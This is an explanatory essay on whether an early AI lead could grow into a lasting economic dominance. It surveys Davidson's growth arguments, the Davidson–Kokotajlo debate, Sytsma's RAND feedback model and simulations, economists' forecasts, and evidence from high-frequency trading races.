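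Arrow also explains why an innovator might prefer to keep information rather than sell it. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Without legal protection, anyone who buys it can copy it and resell it. Selling a model's answers but not the model itself avoids part of this difficulty.

The replacement effect would do little to restrain an AI that moved into new industries. A company that already sells an AI model may hesitate to make that model obsolete. But if the company has never sold drugs or aircraft, it has no profits in those industries to lose. It would have a newcomer's incentives in nearly every field, along with research abilities that ordinary newcomers lack.

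However, hoarding gives up some of the protection that Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist relied on, because a secret, unlike a patent, doesn't stop others from using an invention they discover independently. Secrecy also makes it harder to discourage competitors. In Fudenberg and colleagues' models, a follower quits because both firms can see that it will never catch up. A follower that doesn't know how far behind it is has less reason to quit, and if it hides its own progress, it may overtake the leader before the leader notices.

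Hoarding would also make a dangerous lead harder to detect. Akimitsu's index of usage counts only the models that customers use, so a developer could have a small market share while using a far better system for its own research. If Arrow is right, such a secret would not be perfectly safe, because using information productively reveals at least part of it. Even if no employee left, competitors could study any product that reached the market.

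## Whether the leading economy could outgrow the rest of the world

Innovators usually pass most of their gains on to customers, but many of those customers live in the same country, so the country may keep gains that its companies pass on. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He thinks this growth could give the country a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression toward others. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent it.

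### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and after a century of equal growth it still would be.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, and its growth would become superexponential.

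This may have a precedent. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is that more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI systems could restore it by taking the place of the extra people.

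To show what superexponential growth does to a lead, Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The equation makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. With *k* = 0.05 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the gap opens like this:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
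|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite at time 10, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that even AI capability would be very unlikely to grow in this way, because feedback loops work in separate steps. But growth can be superexponential without ever becoming infinite, and that would be enough for Davidson's argument.

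Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both follow the same growth path. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, the follower is about 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as the follower's.

This assumes that a larger economy is further along the same path, which is often wrong. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology. If that were true of any two countries, Britain would now be 90 years behind the United States. It isn't, partly because the United States has far more people and partly because the two countries share most of their technology.

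### Getting to half of the world economy

The equation also treats each country as if it grew alone. Since countries trade, Davidson thinks it would be more accurate to say that bigger trading blocs grow faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, those countries, which produce the other 75%, would outgrow it.

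Davidson doubts that a country with less than half of world output could get past half by making deals with other countries one at a time, because it would have little bargaining power if its share was going to shrink without a deal. A country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, though it might manage with less if its rivals failed to trade as a single bloc.

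Davidson considers it quite plausible that leading in AI would bring the United States above half of world output. He points to Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and calculates that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. He applies the increase to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, because multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give more than 100%. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 8/11 of the total, or about 73%. The same calculation takes China from 20% to about 67%.

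The arithmetic is sound, since Britain's ratio to the rest of the world also rose a little more than eightfold, but the comparison makes a weak forecast. Britain's rise took four centuries, some of them before the Industrial Revolution, and its share of the world economy started tiny and never came near half. The example shows that a leading country's share can grow a lot, but not that a country that already has a quarter of the world economy can match Britain's rise.

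A bloc of allies could outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could. Davidson's rounded shares of the world economy are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. On these numbers, the bloc would lose its majority if any member left.

A majority of world output might still not be enough, because no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. The United States would keep its share and still outgrow the others, and an economy that doubled every year would soon make up the loss. The United States could also cut its trade ties gradually, so that its output never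 fell, or threaten a break to get better terms of trade.

This works only if a halt in trade shrinks everyone's output by about the same proportion. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output when trade stops. If its output falls by two-thirds while everyone else's falls by half, each side ends up with 20% of the original world total, and the United States no longer has a majority.

### Keeping the technology at home

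Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, and Yudkowsky explained China's rapid growth the same way. Copying in AI can be very easy. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing the model with a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model that is for sale, and buy robots to take apart.

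When an American company sells a machine to a German one, both gain, but other German companies also learn something about how to build it. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to care about this, so a government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban such sales or make foreigners pay for what they learned. A ban would make its own citizens poorer in the short run.

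Production might also move abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable when it worked with them. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

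He sees two ways a leader might try to prevent all this. A small group could seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and block any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing limits on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same in reverse. RAND has modeled how much leakage a leader could tolerate when two blocs compete.

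Like Bostrom's plotters, the members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would later do the same to the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

### Would copying speed up too?

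Kokotajlo thought this conclusion was too cautious. In an online discussion of the essay, he argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a foreign engineer would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the people who now know the secrets.

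Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying. He argued that a copier starts with extra clues, so a follower's AI should be able to copy a product at least as quickly as the leader's AI invented it. But he and Kokotajlo had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader with AI far beyond human level and followers with nothing similar, while Davidson assumed that followers would have slightly worse AI of their own or could buy access to the leader's.

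They came closer to agreeing on what a six-month lead would mean. Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, such a lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He agreed that Germany, using Chinese AI that was six months behind, might well be too slow at copying. But an intelligence explosion that relies on better software must eventually run out. The followers would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and if building the new robots and factories took many more years, they would have time to catch up.

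Kokotajlo expected the two stages to overlap. He thought that by the time the followers' AI was nearly as good, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry and could cut everyone else off. He argued that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he noted that the United States has more than ten times as much computing power as Israel and would probably catch up quickly, so he had to assume that the six-month gap would last.

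The same assumption was a problem for Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, because a clock-time lead shrinks if most ideas are shared. This time he gave reasons to expect less sharing. These are good reasons if the leader keeps its best AI to itself, but much weaker if competing companies sell access to their best AI.

Suppliers could also demand a large share of the gains. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader and deal with the runner-up six months later. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep important data offline and in people's heads. He also thought that replacing ASML's machines would take many months, even with the suppliers' help. He found it a stronger argument that the leader might sabotage its rivals and so remain the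 only one with such AI for years, which would leave ASML with nobody else to wait for.

Davidson also pointed out that many of the new robots would be made in Europe. Kokotajlo compared this to the factories, mines and railroads that European colonizers built in Africa, India and the Americas, and thought that where the robots were made would not change who came out ahead. Davidson called the analogy chilling but noted that foreign governments could tax the factories on their soil. He still thought the outcome was less certain than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo agreed that taxes would bring those governments a substantial part of the profits if the leader allowed it, but questioned how much of outer space the money could buy.

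### The calculation for a single company

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he still finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a single company can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals.

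The company would then need to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings, before somebody else's AI caught up. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. That is far too much to buy, so the company would have to use machines that build more machines. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has.

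Davidson expected doubling to take about a year just after human-level AI arrives. At that speed, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) supports his estimate, calculating from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the method uses tables of what industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if labor were free. The two estimates may not be entirely independent, since Binder commented on Davidson's essay before publication.

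Davidson later decided that he had started the race for capital too early, with the company's first human-level AI. The company does not need to win until its intelligence explosion runs out and a rival catches up, and by then it would have much better AI and more experience with robots. A reader also noted that each doubling might be shorter than the last, in which case a first doubling of about 2.4 months could be enough.

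After building a simple model, Davidson thought the most plausible way for a company to outgrow the rest of the world involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots whose number initially doubled every month. He still thought the company would probably fail, but he considered its chances better than he had before. The result depends mainly on a guess about future machines, because nobody has built anything close to a factory that can copy itself in a month.

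### Claiming the solar system

Even a country that had outgrown the world might not stay ahead. Once it ran out of new technology to discover, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns. The most important is sunlight, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the energy in the solar system, its rivals could copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

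He leaves open whether the first country to reach these resources would take a larger share of them than its share of world output. A country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of them, especially if others foresaw the danger and competed hard. It might get more than 90% if being early was a big enough advantage, or if it could reassure the others that it would respect their sovereignty.

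The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that moving first can bring a large advantage. In its example, a country mines asteroids to build solar collectors around the Sun, then uses their power to mine more. After four years, the collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. If the country had started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The essay also says that asteroid mining is already legal under American law.

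In a comment on the essay, Davidson said he could not tell whether this advantage was specific to space or came from fast growth in general. He suspected that growth on Earth might decide the outcome first. Another reader thought a one-year delay would be decisive, so nobody with the technology would wait that long. The essay also describes how a rival could block the sunlight by building closer to the Sun, which would favor the best design, not necessarily the earliest.

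Some advantages seem specific to space. In a podcast from Forethought (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss scarce orbital positions, the chance to learn from more attempts, and materials already in space, which nobody has to launch from Earth. They also discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. A country could also try to keep others out. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone might fill nearby orbits with debris to make launches too difficult for everyone else. So the leader might well take more than its share, but so far these are only possible reasons, not an estimate.

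### Economists expect much slower growth

Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate nearly this much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists what would happen if AI systems surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI could finish years of research in days or months, and robots could help in any home or factory. The economists' median forecast for American growth by 2050 was only 3.5% a year.

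On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, so they were not simply assuming that AI would stall. Moderate progress would include robots that wash dishes as quickly as people. Most of the disagreement about growth among the experts surveyed came from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy.

In 2021, Davidson discounted an older survey in which every expert expected growth per person to average less than 5% a year until 2100, partly because nobody had asked the experts to consider advanced AI. Experts have since been asked to consider it, so their forecasts can no longer be discounted for that reason. However, Karger and colleagues cite researchers who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

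The economists' main theoretical reason is *weak links*. Most products require many different tasks, so the slowest task limits the rest. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can do certain calculations very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. Growth accelerates only after the vast majority of these bottlenecks are gone. He also gives the example of software, which is about 2% of the American economy. In his model, an infinite amount of software would make the country only 2% richer.

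Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to decades of American data. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their estimates suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable sometime after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects annual growth of at least 30% by then, on the assumption that automation will happen sooner.

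Weak links could delay the superexponential growth in Davidson's argument for decades, although we can infer less from them about what would happen once machines could do everything. They also make it more dangerous for a country to cut itself off, because lacking a single essential product could hold back its whole economy.

In Davidson's example, the leader starts 50% larger than the follower and stays 14 years ahead. How much larger it eventually becomes depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows how many times the follower's size the leader reaches if both grow at a given rate for at least 14 years.

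| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | Leader's size compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, if AI advances rapidly | 1.6 times |
| 13% | Fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti | 5.5 times |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor | 39 times |
| 100% | Binder, for a fully automated economy | 16,000 times |

At 3.5%, the leader barely improves its position. Even at 13%, its advantage over the follower would end up smaller than the one the United States already has over Britain.

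## A model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

Davidson's leader outgrows everyone else because bigger economies grow faster. A lead could also reinforce itself in other ways. The leader might learn from its users how to improve its AI, or spend its extra income on chips that its rivals can't afford. Meanwhile, the rivals copy what they can, which shrinks the lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) combines these effects in one model to find out when those that widen the lead would outweigh the copying.

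The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* if its lead keeps widening by itself, so that the follower could not realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Because this depends on whether the gap is growing rather than on its size, even a bloc that is barely ahead might have a decisive advantage. Sytsma adds that such an advantage need not bring military or political dominance.

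### Three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs:

- Δ*x*, the technology gap, compares how good their AI and production methods are.
- Δ*z*, the deployment gap, compares how much AI adds to their labor forces.
- Δ*h*, the hardware gap, compares their capacity to run AI, including chips, data centers and electricity.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the income gap Δ*y* is Δ*x* + Δ*z*. A leader with technology twice as good and 1.5 times the deployment would therefore have three times the follower's income per person.

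These are the yearly rates at which the gaps change:

- technology: φ + λxΔ*x* + βΔ*z*
- deployment: ξ + ρΔ*x* + λzΔ*z* − τ(Δ*z* − Δ*h*)
- hardware: ψ + λhΔ*h* + μΔ*y*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a fixed period and then fades. After that, the technology gap shrinks if the follower copies quickly, and grows as the leader learns from using its AI more widely. The deployment gap grows when better technology makes AI worth using in more places, and shrinks as the follower adopts AI too. The hardware gap grows when the leader spends its extra income on more capacity, and shrinks as the follower builds its own.

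The τ term applies only when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. In that case, a shortage of hardware limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so Δ*h* replaces Δ*z* in the technology equation.

Sytsma had little evidence for some of these strengths and tried a wide range of values for each:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range | Basis for the range |
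|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast past research loses value; forecasts of automated AI research |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centers |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No data |
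| ρ | Extra deployment due to better technology | 0 to 1 | No data |
| μ | Extra hardware due to higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of national output |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |

### When learning beats copying

In the simplest case, the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, so each gap would close if the other did not keep it open. Suppose both gaps eventually change at the same steady percentage rate *g*. The first two equations become

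- *g*Δ*x* = λxΔ*x* + βΔ*z*
- *g*Δ*z* = ρΔ*x* + λzΔ*z*

Moving the λ terms to the left, multiplying the two equations together and canceling the gaps gives

(*g* − λx)(*g* − λz) = βρ

When *g* is zero, the left side is λx × λz, and it rises as *g* rises. So *g* is positive, and the gaps widen, exactly when

βρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

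Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.25, then βρ is 0.0625, which is greater than λxλz (0.04), and the gaps eventually grow by 5% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.15, then βρ is 0.0225, which is less than 0.04, and the gaps shrink by 5% a year. Whether the lead is temporary or permanent therefore depends on a fairly small difference in β and ρ, which nobody has measured.

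A lead that grows by 5% a year widens slowly at first, because the 5% applies to the logarithm of the income ratio. A leader with 1.3 times the follower's income would have about 1.7 times as much after 14 years, and would need 57 years to have a hundred times as much. The leader would technically have a decisive advantage throughout, but something could change during those decades.

An intelligence explosion makes λx positive, because better AI then speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap faster than copying closes it. Since λz is negative, λx × λz is negative, so the condition holds for any values of β and ρ, and any lead, however small, will grow.

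### From income to hardware

One might expect a shortage of chips to protect the follower, since the leader can't deploy AI that it has no hardware to run. In the short run it does. But a richer bloc can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. Sytsma finds that with fast investment, this loop widens the gap if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

assuming again that λx is negative. In Sytsma's scaling, a μ of 0.01 represents spending of about 1% of national output. With λx and λh both at −0.2, β would then have to exceed 3.8, far above the highest value in the model. At 5% of output, β has to exceed only 0.6, and at 10% it has to exceed 0.2. So this loop depends on spending on a scale that Sytsma compares to wartime mobilization. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was only about 0.4% of world output.

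This loop can work even when AI technology spreads fairly freely. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed to match leading American systems in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports. R1 narrowed the technology gap but did not give China more data centers. A bloc could therefore catch up in model quality and still fall behind in income.

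Slow investment in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, delays the effect of better technology on income. This gives the follower more time, but when AI hardware is plentiful, it doesn't stop a self-reinforcing technology gap from widening.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. In 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the feedback was too weak to sustain a lead and the blocs converged. In the rest, the gap tended to widen.

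To pick out the most extreme cases, Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years:

| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap would leave the follower barely able to compete on spending. If the leader spent 10% of its output on AI hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. If the two started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to open that gap in 20 years. That difference alone is twice the growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

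A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how many runs converged. This follows from the model's design, in which the head start sets the initial gap and the feedback determines whether it grows.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. The loop from income to hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove two. Flywheels were rare because a growing deployment lead usually outgrew the hardware lead, after which the leader could pull further ahead only by building more hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

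### Responding at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then reran these extreme cases, letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In one response, full-stack denial, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and hardware construction, for example by restricting the leader's supplies. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

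| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25% of the explosion cases.

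The responses do poorly against an explosion partly because Sytsma assumed they would be weak. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can make λx negative only if λx started below 0.06. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more could do much better. We can't tell from the model whether such a policy exists, or how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose it.

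Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. This is plausible for an intelligence explosion, but the results without one fit it less well. At a fivefold gap, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial, and starting somewhat earlier made little difference. The percentages in that column also come from only about 80 runs.

### How much the percentages mean

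These results depend heavily on the ranges in the first table, and Sytsma warns that they are not forecasts. The figures of 39% to 62% are therefore not estimates of the chance that a leader in AI will end up a hundred times richer than its rival.

The range for λx matters most. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of runs, or roughly 2,500. All of those runs diverge by assumption. About 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought there was a one-in-ten chance that λx is positive would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs, compared with about half of the 4,000 runs here.

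The top of this range also has a questionable basis. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 a year, measured in logarithms, and assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate for the leader. If half of the extra progress matters to the wider economy and a quarter of that is unavailable to the follower, the leader gains about 0.5 a year. But this is the total yearly growth of the technology gap, while λx is the growth per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Using 0.5 for λx therefore understates the leader's gain when the gap is smaller than this and overstates it when the gap is larger.

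The ranges for β and ρ also favor divergence. Each can be as high as 1, while λx × λz is at most 0.108 when λx is negative. If all four numbers are drawn at random from Sytsma's ranges with λx negative, βρ is larger than λx × λz about 86% of the time. The runs that converged did so mostly because of hardware constraints.

The head starts can also be large. With middle values for φ and ξ and no feedback, a three-month head start would make the leader's income about 1.3 times the follower's, and a two-year head start more than seven times. The runs with longer head starts therefore provide little evidence about whether a modest lead is enough. The three-month runs are more relevant to Kokotajlo's question, although they depend on the same assumptions about λx.

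About 28% of all runs were on a diverging path but did not reach a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma classifies them as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep widening if nothing changed. In practice, a follower that was only slightly poorer after two decades would still have plenty of ways to respond.

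The model keeps the strength of every feedback constant, though these strengths would probably change in that time. Sytsma notes that copying might get faster as the gap grows, because there would be more to copy. In that case, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. Copying might instead get harder, as Bostrom suspected. The value of deployment data could also rise or fall.

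The model also has only two blocs, with no trade in goods between them. It leaves out allies and neutral suppliers such as ASML. A third bloc could help the follower catch up, or could overtake both.

Finally, the main model assumes that AI can do everything human workers can, so work that only people can do never slows the leader down. An appendix drops this assumption, and a decisive advantage is still possible. But as long as people still do much of the work, a lead in deployment affects income less. If the weak links that Jones describes last for decades, the changes the model projects over 20 years could take much longer, even if the model is right about their direction.

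### Which numbers to measure

Sytsma recommends that governments track how strong the feedback is, as well as who has the best AI. Measuring β, ρ and λx would help most in determining whether the leader is on a converging or a diverging path. These measurements would have to be quite precise, because small changes in β and ρ can turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

One could measure β by training two copies of a model, only one of them on data from its use, and seeing how the difference in quality grows with the amount of use. The closest public evidence comes from Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the underlying model using conversations with real users. Seven of the eight versions released to the public made people use the characters more, with increases of up to 8.8% in the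 breadth of use and 19.4% in its depth. This suggests that β can be above zero. But the main training signal was trained reviewers' judgments, so it's unclear how much the users' data contributed. A more engaging chat character also isn't necessarily better at work that would make a country richer.

ρ depends on how much a lead in quality increases the leader's use of AI relative to the follower's. Sales on OpenRouter suggest that customers don't choose models on quality alone. Closed models, which customers can use but not download, handled about 80% of the text processed there in mid-2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American companies handled only 23%, although their total use was still rising. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also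 finds that the leading models change frequently and that none is best for every purpose.

This evidence has two weaknesses. As *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out, OpenRouter's figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch models more slowly. More importantly, ρ concerns how much AI each bloc uses, whoever made it. An American company that switches to a Chinese model reduces an American developer's market share but not America's deployment. Estimating ρ would require knowing how much work AI does in each economy and how that changes after one bloc's technology improves.

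λx is the hardest to interpret because it combines two effects. Copying lowers it, and AI that speeds up AI research raises it. Sytsma's lowest value, −0.30, would close about 26% of a technology gap in a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements to pause AI development, uses a much faster rate of copying, about 10.6% of the gap per month. That would close about 72% of the gap in a year if the leader stood still. If λx were that negative and λz were −0.2, βρ would have to exceed about 0.26, not 0.04, for the lead to grow. Gan chose the rate to fit a scenario and did not estimate it from data, but it shows that Sytsma's range may leave out the cases most favorable to followers.

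The evidence is better for the other half of λx. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how useful AI must be in research before AI progress accelerates without more people or chips. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Below that threshold, a developer with better AI would not improve at a faster percentage rate than one with worse AI and the same resources, so its technology lead would not be self-reinforcing even if nobody copied it.

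Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. They took a survey in which engineers at Anthropic thought its AI had made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true effect further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. That acceleration might at first be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, and have much less effect on the wider economy that Sytsma's model describes.

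AI companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has revealed that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding grew 100-fold in six months. But outsiders don't know what that share was at the start, so they can't tell how much of the company's research now depends on AI.

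## Who wins when machines race for the same opportunity

AI companies publish too little for anyone to measure Sytsma's feedbacks directly, but the results are easier to see in fields where machines already compete to be first. Trading firms' computers race to buy mispriced shares, AI forecasters compete to predict the news, and AI systems from rival companies work on the same unsolved problems in mathematics. We can use evidence from each field to learn roughly how long an opportunity lasts, how many competitors share the gains, and whether winning helps a competitor win again.

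### Trading in millionths of a second

SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its price should move with the price of S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago. But when the futures price jumps, some traders are briefly still offering SPY at the old price. A computer that reacts in time can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made the firms faster, but the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same, according to the Richmond Fed's summary of the research.

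Trading firms racing for the same opportunity compete on speed alone, unlike makers of laboratory-grown diamonds, where each new producer pushed the price down. An exchange processes orders one at a time, so the first order to arrive takes the whole gain, even if a hundred others arrive a few microseconds (millionths of a second) later. Even if every firm had identical equipment and reacted at the same instant, one of them would still be first.

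To study who wins trading races, researchers also need to know who lost, but ordinary market data leave out failed orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full records for nine weeks in 2015, which the exchange was legally required to provide on request. The records contained 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

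The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the top three won about 55%. The same six firms were the first losers in 87% of races, so both the winner and the first loser came from this group in at least 69% of races.

A tiny lead was enough to win a race, but no firm could rely on having one. In about 4% of races, the winning order reached the exchange slightly after the losing one and won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Slower firms lost out most consistently. Traders outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers that the racers took, by volume, but won only about a fifth of the races.

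The average race was worth about £2, and in one race out of five the winner would have been losing money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all such races in the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year, less than a tenth of Nvidia's current quarterly profit.

Winning helps a firm win again, up to a point. Firms can spend their profits on microwave links, specialized chips and rooftops close to an exchange, and earlier research found that faster firms earn more. But better equipment doesn't make the prize bigger, because the winner can buy only the shares offered at the old price, and rivals can buy similar equipment. The profits seem to help a firm keep up with its rivals more than get far ahead of them.

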